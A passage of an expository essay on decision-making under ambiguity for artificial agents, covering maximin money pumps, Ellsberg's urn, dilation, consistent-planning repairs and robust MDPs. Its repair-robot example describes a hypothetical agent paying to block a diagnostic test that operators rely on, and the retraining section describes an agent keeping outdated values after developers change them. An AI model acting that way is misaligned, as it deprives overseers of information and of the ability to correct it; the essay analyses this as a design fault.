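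Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent gives an unrelated proposition U a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A ticket that pays 10 on heads is worth 5, while the lowest expected value of a ticket that pays 10 if U is true is 2. The agent holds the heads ticket with a fee of 0.1, which reduces its value to 4.9. A dealer will announce whether exactly one of "heads" and U is true. The agent may then swap its ticket for the U ticket, which has no fee.

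If the two match, the tickets pay the same apart from the fee, so the agent swaps. If they don't match, the heads ticket pays only when U is false. Its lower expectation is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, less than the U ticket's 2, so the agent swaps in this case too. The agent foresees that it will end up with the U ticket, which it now values at 2. If the dealer offers to cancel the announcement for another 0.1, the agent pays and keeps the heads ticket, worth 4.8 after both fees. It could have kept that ticket at 4.9 by refusing every offer, but it knows that it wouldn't.

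The agent would pay almost 2.9 to avoid hearing the announcement. Elga and Gustafsson's proof covers any agent, whether or not it uses maximin, that has complete preferences and would rather bet on heads than on U, and on tails than on U being false. The agent must also ignore possibilities that new evidence has ruled out and prefer not to pay small penalties. Agents that follow the smooth ambiguity model are among those covered. The main way to avoid this result is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. Elga and Gustafsson set this approach aside and refer readers to its critics.

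### Hammond's theorem

A theorem published by the economist Peter Hammond in 1988 helps to explain why each of these defences has to give something up. Its two main conditions must hold in every finite decision tree. First, an agent that chooses step by step should find acceptable exactly what it would accept if it chose a whole plan at once. Second, its choice at any point should be the same as if the problem had started there. An agent that meets these and some further technical conditions must maximise expected utility using a single probability distribution. Hammond calls the first condition consequentialism, although economists who study ambiguity often use that word for the second.

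A maximin agent that looks ahead violates the first demand, because it pays to cancel the announcement when it chooses step by step but would never do so if it chose a whole plan at once. Thornley's agent violates the second demand. It refuses to swap Y for the marked-down X only because it earlier turned down X without the fee, and it might accept the same swap if it had started with Y.

The second demand seems easier to give up in an artificial agent. A designer can add a record of past options, and the agent loses nothing by consulting it when its current preferences don't settle the choice. A resolute maximin agent has to do more, because it must sometimes act against its current preferences.

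### Who would run the pump?

An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets misses a sure gain of 5, but nobody profits from its refusal, because the 5 would have come from whoever offered the bets. An agent could also miss sure gains in ordinary business, where nobody is betting against it. If it ran a kiosk, for example, it might refuse to stock ice cream because it could rain and umbrellas because it could stay dry, and so miss a sure profit from stocking both.

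The circular trade requires a dealer, who only needs to find two tickets between which the agent has no preference and to know that the agent disregards what it has turned down. The dealer doesn't need to know anything about the true state. Mahtani points out that such an agent is hard to predict, but this gives the agent little protection, because the dealer loses nothing when the agent refuses an offer. An agent that accepted half of the permitted swaps at random would lose an average of 1 unit for every four offers.

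Elga and Gustafsson's pump is harder to run. The dealer has to know how the agent compares known chances with ambiguous ones and control when the news comes out. The dealer also has to convince the agent that it will hear the news unless it pays, because an agent that can keep its ticket and avoid the news for free has no reason to pay.

Someone with a copy of the agent's software could search for a profitable sequence of bets before offering any. A single prior doesn't fully protect an agent against this, since Omega used that kind of knowledge to take money from Bob. If the agent relies on memory, its record also has to cover every copy that trades from the same account. Otherwise, a dealer could persuade one copy to swap X for Y and another to swap Y for the marked-down X.

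## Why might such an agent abandon its own plan?

A maximin agent can abandon its own plan even when nobody is trying to exploit it. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. A Bayesian agent with one prior has this property, but a maximin agent that updates each prior in its credal set separately can lose it after learning a single true fact, even one it allowed for when it made the plan.

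### The urn in two steps

Suppose a referee draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn (30 black balls and 60 red or yellow ones) out of the agent's sight. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 10. If not, the referee announces "not yellow", and the agent bets on black or red, winning 10 if correct.

At the start, a plan to bet on black is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", and a plan to bet on red is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow". If the referee then announces "not yellow" and the urn holds r red balls, the probability of black becomes 30/(30 + r), which is 1/3 if there are 60 red balls and 1 if there are none.

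| Choice if the ball is not yellow | Lower expectation at the start | Lower expectation after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Back black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Back red | 6.67 | 0 |

So the agent plans to back red, hears the announcement, and backs black.

Before the announcement, the plan to back red wins with probability 2/3 under every model, because it also wins on yellow and an urn with fewer red balls has more yellow ones. If the urn has no red balls, backing red always fails, but the agent faces that choice only a third of the time and wins on yellow the rest of the time. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it can no longer win on yellow, and this urn becomes the worst case for backing red. Prior-by-prior updating also keeps this model in the set without discounting it, even though it gave the announcement a probability of only 1/3 and the model with sixty red balls gave it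 a probability of 1.

A Bayesian with any one of these distributions would keep to its plan. If it thought red more likely than black at the start, it would still think so after learning "not yellow". The maximin agent switches because the distribution that is worst for its plan changes when it learns this.

Suppose the agent can foresee the switch and ask the referee to keep quiet. It would then choose between black and red without knowing whether the ball was yellow, and would still win if it was. With no news to change its preferences, it would back red, which is worth 6.67. If it let the referee speak, it would end up with "black or yellow", which is worth 3.33 at the start. It would therefore give up as much as 3.33 to avoid free, truthful information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, compare such an agent to a statistician who chooses not to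 look at all the available data.

### When free information looks harmful

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never has a reason to pay to stay ignorant in this way. Let P(E<sub>k</sub>) be the probability of each possible finding, and let V(a, E<sub>k</sub>) be the expected value of action a given that finding. An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all the findings, so its expected value is max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> P(E<sub>k</sub>) V(a, E<sub>k</sub>). An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each finding, so its expected value is Σ<sub>k</sub> P(E<sub>k</sub>) max<sub>a</sub> V(a, E<sub>k</sub>). The second value can't be lower than the first, because the agent could always look and then take the action it would have taken anyway.

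"Free" here means that looking changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free in this sense, because it spoils the book.

Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) shows how the result fails for a maximin agent. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

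If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet is then worth between −1 and 3, so the agent declines it and gets 0. It declines whichever urn was selected, so it would pay up to 1 not to find out.

Bradley and Steele describe the credal set as a committee to explain what has gone wrong. Mrs. Black is certain that urn X holds all the black marbles, and Mr. White is certain that it holds all the white ones. If Mrs. Black were in charge, she would want to know which urn the marble came from, because she would bet on a draw from X and decline on a draw from Y. She would expect 1.5 from doing this, compared with 1 from betting without knowing the urn. Mr. White would do the opposite and also expect 1.5. But the committee follows the maximin rule, so both members know it will decline the bet if it learns the urn. They therefore agree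 that the committee is better off not knowing which urn was used.

Statisticians call this effect dilation. A sharp probability becomes an interval whatever the agent learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Roger White that makes dilation look especially strange. Let X be a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and paints over the heads and tails markings, so you can't tell which side is which. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then tosses the coin.

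Before you see how the coin lands, your probability of heads is one half. If "X" lands face up, the coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so your probability of heads now equals your probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" lands face up, heads requires X to be false, and the range is the same. A maximin agent would pay up to 5 before the toss for a ticket that pays 10 on heads, but would pay nothing for it after seeing either side.

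White objects that if you know your probability will soon be the whole interval, it should be the whole interval already. This appeals to the reflection principle, which requires your present probabilities to match the average of those you expect to have later. The encyclopedia answers that each distribution in the set obeys the principle. One that gives X a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "X" lands face up and 0.1 if "not X" does, which averages to 0.5. The interval is the same either way, but each distribution has moved to a different place within it.

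That is a good defence of the beliefs, but it doesn't help a maximin agent. The agent values the ticket using the bottom of the interval, which is 0 whichever side lands face up. An agent can also change its plan without dilation. In the two-step urn, the agent's probability of black becomes an interval after "not yellow", but after "yellow" the agent knows the ball isn't black.

A more permissive decision rule reduces the problem. Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality an agent is always permitted to accept free information, though it may sometimes also be permitted to pay to avoid it. In the two-urn example, Mrs. Black can't predict whether a committee that uses maximality will bet once it knows the urn. Looking is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on what the committee would do with each urn, while paying a small fee not to look is worth slightly less than 1, so neither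 choice is clearly better.

Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets improves on this, so they require only that a rule never oblige an agent to avoid free information. This seems reasonable as a minimum standard of rationality, but a designer would probably want more, since an agent permitted to pay to avoid information will sometimes do so.

### Are Ellsberg's choices to blame?

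Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these problems discredit the preferences that Ellsberg's urn was meant to justify. They count a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it after hearing it analyzed. They argue that anyone who saw where Ellsberg's choices lead over time ought to be embarrassed by them, even though the choices look respectable on their own. They add that a credal set hardly deserves to be called a belief if the agent revises it according to what the agent stands to gain.

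Their most striking example concerns an agent that does keep to its plan. In this version of the game, yellow pays nothing unless the agent has paid a non-refundable cost S in advance, in which case yellow pays 10. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, backs black or red for 10 as before. With S at 3, the four possible plans have these lower expectations:

- pay and back red: 6.67 − 3 = 3.67
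- don't pay and back black: 3.33
- pay and back black: 3.33 − 3 = 0.33
- don't pay and back red: 0.

The agent pays, and backs red if the ball isn't yellow. If S rises above 3.33, it keeps its money and backs black instead. At S = 4, for example, paying and backing red is worth only 2.67. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, any payment it made has gained it nothing and can't be recovered. It faces the same choice between black and red whether or not it paid, yet it backs red if it paid and black if it didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that this violates one of the first lessons in economics, which is to ignore costs that can't be recovered.

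Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the cost is a distraction. Even with S at zero, an agent that would have won on yellow still backs red, and one that wouldn't have still backs black. The cost only affects which of these positions the agent ends up in. Either way, its choice depends on a prize it can no longer win, which violates consequentialism, the requirement that a decision depend only on what can still happen.

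An agent with Ellsberg's preferences plans to back black if yellow pays nothing and red if yellow pays 10. Dynamic consistency requires it to carry out its plan in each game. Consequentialism requires it to make the same choice in both games after learning "not yellow", because the remaining payoffs are identical. The agent can't meet both requirements, since backing the same color in both games breaks its plan in one of them.

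The argument doesn't depend on the maximin rule or on prior-by-prior updating, so changing either won't remove the conflict as long as the agent keeps Ellsberg's preferences. Siniscalchi concludes that a theorist can have any two of three things: full freedom in an agent's attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. One partial compromise is to use rectangular sets, which preserve consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting the agent's attitudes to ambiguity.

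### Naive, far-sighted and committed agents

A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best and assumes it will follow through. A far-sighted agent works out what it will want to do later and chooses the best plan among those it would follow. A committed agent uses resolute choice, which means it sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. All three start with the same credal set, and the table shows what each does when S is 3.

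| Agent | Pays 3? | Backs after "not yellow" | Net result if black | Net result if red | Net result if yellow | Lower expectation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Far-sighted | No | Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Committed | Yes | Red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 3.67 |

The naive agent pays because it expects to bet on red, but then it bets on black. The far-sighted agent knows that it would bet on black, so it refuses to pay. It would refuse even if S were a tiny fraction of a unit, because in its worst case the urn holds no yellow balls and paying gains it nothing. A committed agent can never do worse than the other two, as measured by the lower expectation at the start, because it could adopt any plan that they end up following.

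Siniscalchi and his opponents both reject naive choice, because it can leave an agent with less in every state than another available plan would have given it. They disagree about the far-sighted agent. Siniscalchi objects to calling it averse to information, because letting the referee speak would give it information but also make the decision depend on its later preferences instead of its present ones. He compares this to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. That person need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

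Free information could never harm an agent that could commit to any plan, because the agent could commit to ignoring what it learned. Siniscalchi separates the value of information from the value of commitment with a variant of the two-step urn. If the agent isn't told whether the ball is yellow, it can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, for a value of at most 3.33. If it is told, it can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and choose between black and red when it isn't. An agent that could commit would plan to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, and its plan would be worth 6.67. An agent that can't commit will bet on black instead, which leaves it with 3.33. The information therefore adds 3.33 with commitment, and the lack of commitment cancels that gain exactly. In a richer example, the information keeps some of its value even without commitment.

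Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already argued that an appeal to commitment is out of place here. A smoker who flushes away his cigarettes is protecting himself from a craving he can't reason away. But an agent's way of representing uncertainty is a mental construct, which it can replace if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had the chance to reconsider. If it still prefers black after hearing "not yellow", a theorist has to accept that preference, just as he would accept the smoker's craving.

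This is a fair reply for a person whose preferences are settled. It is less persuasive for an artificial agent, whose designer decides how it will choose later. But the designer doesn't have to go back to a single prior, because the agent could keep its credal set and carry out its original plan. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) takes another position between the two sides. Nehring agrees that the literature on ambiguity aversion has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. However, he thinks rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness, which makes it depend on context and can justify breaking the usual consistency conditions.

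Siniscalchi has doubts about giving up consequentialism, because some methods of keeping an agent to its plan work by changing its beliefs. Suppose the agent also knows that Ellsberg's urn holds no more red balls than black ones. After learning that the ball drawn is not yellow, it can bet on black or red. Under an update rule that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff designed to protect the original plan, the agent may treat black and red as equally likely if a yellow ball would have paid the same prize. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the probability of black ranges from 1/2 to 1. The agent has the same information in both cases but faces ambiguity only in the second. It could avoid this by storing its plan instead of changing its beliefs to protect it.

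### A machine that replans at every step

Many automatic controllers work out the best plan from their current situation, carry out its first action, and start again when the next observation arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the economist Mark Machina, who describes this approach as "snipping" the decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away. Such a controller satisfies consequentialism because it keeps no record of the branches it has passed. It therefore can't be a committed agent, and whether it is naive or far-sighted depends on how it predicts its own later choices.

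Suppose a robot has to repair a pump. One third of such failures come from a worn bearing, and the rest come from a blocked valve or a faulty sensor, in unknown proportions. The robot has time to replace the sensor and one other part, either the bearing or the valve. A working pump is worth 10. A free test will soon show whether the sensor is at fault. The numbers match those of the two-step urn, with the bearing as black, the valve as red and the sensor as yellow.

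If the robot assumes that it will follow its current plan, it intends to replace the valve unless the test finds a faulty sensor. Suppose it must first drain a pipe to reach the valve, which loses it 1 unit. Including that loss, the plan's lower expectation is 5.67, compared with 3.33 for leaving the pipe alone and replacing the bearing, so the robot drains the pipe. The test then finds no fault in the sensor. When the robot replans, the lower expectation is 3.33 for replacing the bearing and 0 for replacing the valve, so it replaces the bearing. Whatever the fault turns out to be, the robot is 1 unit worse off than if it had planned to replace the bearing from the start.

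A robot that predicts its own replanning would behave differently. If someone has already drained the pipe and the robot skips the test, it will replace both the sensor and the valve, which is worth 6.67. If it runs the test, it expects to replace the bearing whenever the sensor is sound, a plan worth 3.33. So it skips the test, and would give up as much as 3.33 to prevent the test. This could be a serious fault if the operators also rely on the test results. They might suspect the robot of hiding something when it was only avoiding a change of plan.

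A committed robot runs the test and then replaces the valve, as it planned. But if a second robot with the same credal set arrives after an engineer has ruled out the sensor, it updates its set and replaces the bearing. The robots have the same evidence and options, and only the first robot's stored plan explains why they act differently. If that robot restarted halfway through the job and lost its plan, it would switch to the bearing too.

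Commitment can also require much more computation. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein note, a Bayesian can wait to see what happens and then work out its best action for that case alone, while an agent that commits itself has to choose a complete plan in advance. Twenty yes-or-no readings have more than a million possible sequences, and only one will occur. Even a complete plan covers only the observations that the agent's models allow. If something happens that all of them ruled out, the agent has to replan anyway.

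## Can consistent planning be restored, and at what cost?

In the two-step urn, the maximin agent plans to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, but switches to black once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. A designer can prevent this switch by enlarging the agent's credal set, changing how the agent updates it, or making the agent follow its original plan. With an enlarged set, the agent chooses black from the start, while the other two methods keep it on red.

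### Enlarging the credal set

Thirty of the 90 balls are black, so under every distribution in the agent's set, the probability of "not yellow" times the probability of black given "not yellow" is 1/3. Black can therefore be certain given "not yellow" only if the probability of "not yellow" is as low as 1/3. This link makes the plan to back red look good at the start, but it no longer counts in the plan's favor once the agent has heard the announcement.

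A rectangular set has no such links. For an agent that will learn whether some event E has happened, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write the condition as

M = {αμ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)μ<sub>2</sub> : α<sub>min</sub> ≤ α ≤ α<sub>max</sub>, μ<sub>1</sub> ∈ M<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub> ∈ M<sub>2</sub>}.

Here α is the probability of E, M<sub>1</sub> is the set the agent would hold after learning E, and M<sub>2</sub> is the set it would hold after learning that E is false. M must contain every combination of a possible value of α, a model from M<sub>1</sub>, and a model from M<sub>2</sub>.

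Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that a maximin agent that ignores branches it can no longer reach is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. It can then value a plan by working backwards from the end:

V<sub>t</sub> = min<sub>m∈P<sub>t</sub></sub> E<sub>m</sub>[u<sub>t</sub> + δV<sub>t+1</sub>],

where u<sub>t</sub> is the utility received at step t, δ is the discount on later utility, and P<sub>t</sub> contains the possible distributions over what the agent learns next. The same property makes some robust planning problems quick to solve.

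Every credal set has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the urn, let α be the probability of "not yellow" and β the probability of black given "not yellow". Both range from 1/3 to 1, and in the hull they vary independently. The plan to back red loses only if the ball is black, so it is worth 10(1 − αβ), which falls to 0 when α and β are both 1. The plan to back black loses only if the ball is red, so it is worth 10(1 − α(1 − β)), which is never below 3.33. The agent therefore plans to back black, and it still prefers black after hearing "not yellow".

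The distribution that ruins the plan to bet on red describes an urn with 90 black balls. The agent knows that only 30 are black, but its set of distributions no longer reflects that. The damage is smaller if the original set is narrower. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower set in their own version of the example, equivalent here to an urn with between 15 and 45 red balls.

| Possible red balls | Credal set | Probability of black | Plan to back red | Plan to back black |
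|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Original | 1/3 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 0 to 60 | Hull | 1/9 to 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 15 to 45 | Original | 1/3 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 15 to 45 | Hull | 1/5 to 5/9 | 4.44 | 5 |

With the hull, the agent has no reason to pay the referee to keep quiet, because it would back black with or without the announcement. But the hull also distorts choices that never involved a reversal. If yellow pays nothing, backing black is just a bet on black, and the agent's lower expectation for that bet is now 1.11. It would therefore sell the bet for 1.20, even though everyone knows the bet wins 10 a third of the time.

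Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the hull as an enlarged panel of experts. Their decision maker follows the experts when they all agree and otherwise uses maximin. To avoid later reversals, the panel adds members who combine one expert's forecast of the news with another's view of what would follow from it. On the urn, one expert might think there are no yellow balls and another that there are no red ones. A new member would agree with the first that the ball won't be yellow and with the second that any ball that isn't yellow must be black. That is the urn with 90 black balls, which neither expert believed in. The decision maker could also avoid reversals by following only one expert, but Bastianello and colleagues see no objective way to pick the best one.

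Epstein and Schneider accept that the hull reverses the natural ranking of the two plans, and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in cases like the urn. They defend the hull elsewhere by distinguishing the models an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The set used for decisions also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from later choices, so it need not contain only models the agent considers possible.

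Many problems need no enlargement. In Epstein and Schneider's example of an ambiguous random walk, a quantity moves up or down by one at each step, and the agent knows only a range for the probability of moving up. If that probability can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 at each step, whatever has happened before, the set is already rectangular. But suppose the agent also knows that the probability is the same at every step. Then a bet that pays 10 if two successive moves go in opposite directions has a lower expectation of 4.8. The hull adds models in which the probability changes between steps. In one of them, the second move repeats the first with probability 0.6, whichever way the first went, so the bet's lower expectation falls to 4.

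Rectangularity also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the referee were going to announce whether the ball was black, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of black is fixed and the split between red and yellow is completely open. So the agent needs different sets for different kinds of announcements about the same urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information the agent has, including the troublesome kinds. This is also a practical problem for a designer, because the guarantee of consistent planning lapses if a sensor reports earlier than expected.

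Replacing the worst-case rule with the smooth ambiguity model doesn't make consistent planning easier. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a smooth agent can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency only if either the ambiguity is confined to one of the two stages, or the curved function is exponential and the agent's beliefs meet a further condition.

### Choosing beliefs to fit the plan

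*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the original set of distributions but changes how the agent updates it. When news arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule only to the distributions that are compatible with its plan and discards the rest. Under the paper's most inclusive rule, the agent first finds the distributions under which its plan is at least as good as every available alternative that gives the same results on the branches the news ruled out. It then calculates the plan's value after the news under each of these distributions and takes the lowest as a threshold. It keeps every distribution in the original set under which the plan's value after the news is at least that threshold.

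In the urn example, backing red is at least as good as backing black if there are thirty or more red balls. With exactly thirty, each bet wins half the time once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, so each is worth 5. The agent therefore keeps only the distributions with thirty to sixty red balls, which put the probability of black between 1/3 and 1/2. Across these distributions, the minimum expected value is 5 for backing red and 3.33 for backing black, so the agent still backs red, as planned.

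The same reasoning works in general. Under the kept distribution that is worst for the plan, no alternative does better than the plan. An alternative's worst case can't be higher than its value under that distribution, so it can't be higher than the plan's worst case.

If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on black and would instead keep the distributions with at most thirty red balls.

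An option the agent turns down can still change its beliefs. Suppose the agent could also take a sure 6 after hearing "not yellow", and yellow again pays 10. At the start, planning to take the 6 has a lowest expected payoff of 6, so the agent still plans to back red, for 6.67. But to keep preferring red to the sure 6 after hearing "not yellow", it has to discard every urn with fewer than 45 red balls, which raises its lowest probability of red from 1/2 to 3/5. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any update rule that keeps the maximin form and always protects the plan must depend on the other available options.

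Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this procedure makes beliefs depend on what the agent stands to gain. They also find it circular, because the agent uses its plan to choose its beliefs and then uses those beliefs to justify the plan, so all it learns from the update is to do what it had already decided to do. Siniscalchi replies that fitting beliefs to the plan is the purpose of the approach, so a critic who dislikes it is expressing a preference about models rather than finding an inconsistency.

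That reply is logically sound, but the updated set poorly reflects what the agent knows. If the agent learned that the ball was not yellow and an operator asked for the probability that it was red, the agent would give a figure of at least one half, even though the evidence allows for an urn with no red balls. The operator would have to know the agent's plan to interpret the answer.

The update also guarantees only that the agent will still prefer the plan it chose. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update of this form can preserve the agent's original ranking of all the plans that remain open. This matters if the agent's first choice becomes unavailable and it has to fall back on its second.

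### Carrying the ruled-out branches forward

Savochkin and colleagues note that if a maximin agent stays fully consistent, its preferences usually lose the maximin form. Infra-Bayesianism allows for this and uses a richer kind of belief. Diffractor and Vanessa report that, for a plain set of environments, they could find no good update rule that also made the agent dynamically consistent.

Their solution is to attach a number to each distribution. Aryal and colleagues describe the finite version, in which a belief is a set of pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Each pair values a payoff function f at λE<sub>μ</sub>(f) + b, and the agent uses the lowest of these values. When it learns that an event L has happened, it updates each pair as follows:

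(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

In this formula, L is 1 on histories where the event happened and 0 elsewhere, and g is the agent's total return over each complete history. The first part of the new pair keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The second part adds the expected return from the histories that have been ruled out.

Suppose the agent starts with an offset of 0 for every distribution, and then hears "not yellow". The two extreme urns become:

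| Urn | Weight on black | Weight on red | Offset | Total for backing red | Total for backing black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red balls | 1/3 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Sixty red balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The lowest totals are 6.67 for backing red and 3.33 for backing black, the same as before the announcement, so the agent backs red. Under prior-by-prior updating, the agent rejected red because of the urn with no red balls. Here the total for that urn also counts its sixty yellow balls, which would have paid the agent, so that urn is no longer the worst case for the plan.

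A Bayesian agent with one distribution doesn't need an offset, because the offset would add the same number to every option. With several distributions, the offsets differ and affect which distribution is worst for each option. The full update also rescales the values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. Rescaling never changes the order of the options, and in this example it doesn't change the numbers either.

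The resulting order matches a 1992 proposal by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler, according to Hanany and Klibanoff. To compare two ways of continuing, the agent asks which would have made the better complete plan at the start, holding fixed the payoffs on the ruled-out branches. This gives up consequentialism, since the agent's choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid.

The agent has to store the weights and the offset for each corner of its set. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update turns straight lines into straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and an agent that starts with two never needs more than two. But to calculate the offsets, the agent needs the return over whole histories, including those that can no longer happen, and not just an ordinary reward for each step.

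The agent also has to know what it would have done on those histories. Suppose a yellow ball pays 10 only if the agent accepts a bet on yellow. If the agent would have accepted, the urn with no red balls has an offset of 6.67 and the agent should bet on red. If it would have declined, every offset is 0 and it should bet on black.

### Committing to a policy at the start

A committed agent stores the policy that looked best at the start and follows it, so it doesn't need to update. In the urn example, it gets 6.67, the same as an agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update.

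A stored policy covers only the choices the agent foresaw. Suppose that after "not yellow", somebody unexpectedly offers the agent a sure 7. An infra-Bayesian agent can evaluate the offer using its weights and offsets. The offer's lowest total is 7, compared with 6.67 for backing red, so the agent accepts. It would turn down a sure 6.5. An agent that had kept only the policy would have no beliefs with which to judge either offer.

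Choosing a whole policy at once can also lead to a better policy than making each choice separately. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two rooms the agent will enter. In either room, it can bet on a claim U, bet against U, or take a sure 4. A winning bet pays 10, and the probability of U, which is independent of the coin, could be anything from 0 to 1. The best deterministic policy is to bet on U in one room and against it in the other. Its lower expectation is 5. But if the agent assumes it would take the sure 4 in the other room, then taking the 4 in this room gives a lower expectation of 4, while either bet gives 2. So an agent that considers one room at a time can settle for a policy worth 4, even if it uses offsets. It has to choose the whole policy first, and the offsets then keep it from changing its mind.

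Both kinds of agent can make choices that look reckless after the news. Suppose yellow pays nothing, and if the agent learns the ball is not yellow, it can bet on black to win 10 or take a sure 9. At the start, a plan to bet on black has an expected value of 3.33 whatever the urn contains. A plan to take the 9 has an expected value of only 3 in the worst case, because there may be no red balls, and the chance of "not yellow" would then be only 1/3. So the agent plans to bet on black and later turns down the 9, even though its chance of winning may by then be as low as 1/3. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives the same result. An agent that uses the hull takes the 9 instead.

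Planning to turn down the 9 maximises the lower expectation at the start. But the worst case for taking the 9 was that the agent might never be offered it, and by the time the agent refuses, it has already received the offer. It is hard to see why a designer would want this behaviour unless the agent will face many such games and the designer cares about its overall results.

### Copies, interruptions and retraining

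The repairs differ in what information the agent must retain from one step to the next. The table shows what each agent does in the original two-step urn example. All lower expectations in the table use the original credal set, which fixes the number of black balls at its known value.

| Repair | Bet after "not yellow" | Lower expectation at the start | What the agent needs besides the evidence |
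|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular hull | Black | 3.33 | The order in which news will arrive |
| Plan-dependent update | Red | 6.67 | Its plan and the other options |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Red | 6.67 | The weights and offsets |
| Stored policy | Red | 6.67 | The policy |

If an interruption wipes the agent's memory and an operator tells the restarted agent only that the ball isn't yellow, all four agents bet on black, much as the repair robot switched to the bearing when it lost its plan. The memory loss changes nothing for the agent with the hull, but the other three need a saved state that survives the interruption.

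An exact copy that inherits the whole memory behaves like the original under any of the repairs. A new copy given just a summary of the evidence matches the original only if both use rectangular sets built for the same order of news. If one copy expects to hear whether the ball is yellow and another expects to hear whether it is black, their sets will differ even on how many black balls the urn might hold. Operators who compare the two copies' forecasts could mistake this difference for a disagreement about the facts.

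Retraining causes trouble when it changes what the agent values. Suppose developers decide, after the announcement, that a win on yellow should have counted for nothing. The agent should now back black, but it backs red because an offset of 6.67 still includes the value of yellow wins for the urn that has no red balls. A stored policy is out of date for the same reason. The plan-dependent agent can't correct its choice from its updated set alone, because it has discarded every urn with fewer than thirty red balls.

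The rectangular hull therefore suits an agent that its operators often restart, copy or retrain, especially if its uncertainty is independent from one step to the next, as in the random walk. If the agent knows of a valuable link between branches, as in the urn, the infra-Bayesian update preserves more of its knowledge. It would be safer for such an agent to save its original credal set, its policy and a log of all its observations, and to recalculate the offsets from these whenever it restarts or its goals change. That takes more storage and computation, and every copy needs access to the same log.

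## What do robust Markov decision processes show?

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, is an MDP whose transition probabilities the designer knows only up to a set. The set C contains every transition model that the designer considers possible. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>P∈C</sub> E<sub>π,P</sub>[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)],

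where r is the reward and γ, a number below 1, is the discount for each step of delay. This is the maximin rule applied to whole policies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates active research on the problem to the mid-2000s. Most of that research uses rectangular sets, which let a maximin agent work backwards from the end without later abandoning its plan.

### One step by hand

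Suppose a workshop machine is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can run it fast for a reward of 10 or slowly for a reward of 7. Running it slowly breaks it with probability 0.1. Running it fast breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and the best guess is 0.2. When the machine is broken, the agent repairs it for a reward of −10, and it works again at the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

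Let V(s) be the best worst-case return from state s, and let C(s, a) be the set of possible distributions over the next state after action a. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [r(s, a) + γ min<sub>p∈C(s,a)</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′)V(s′)].

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. Robust value iteration puts a guess for V into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats.

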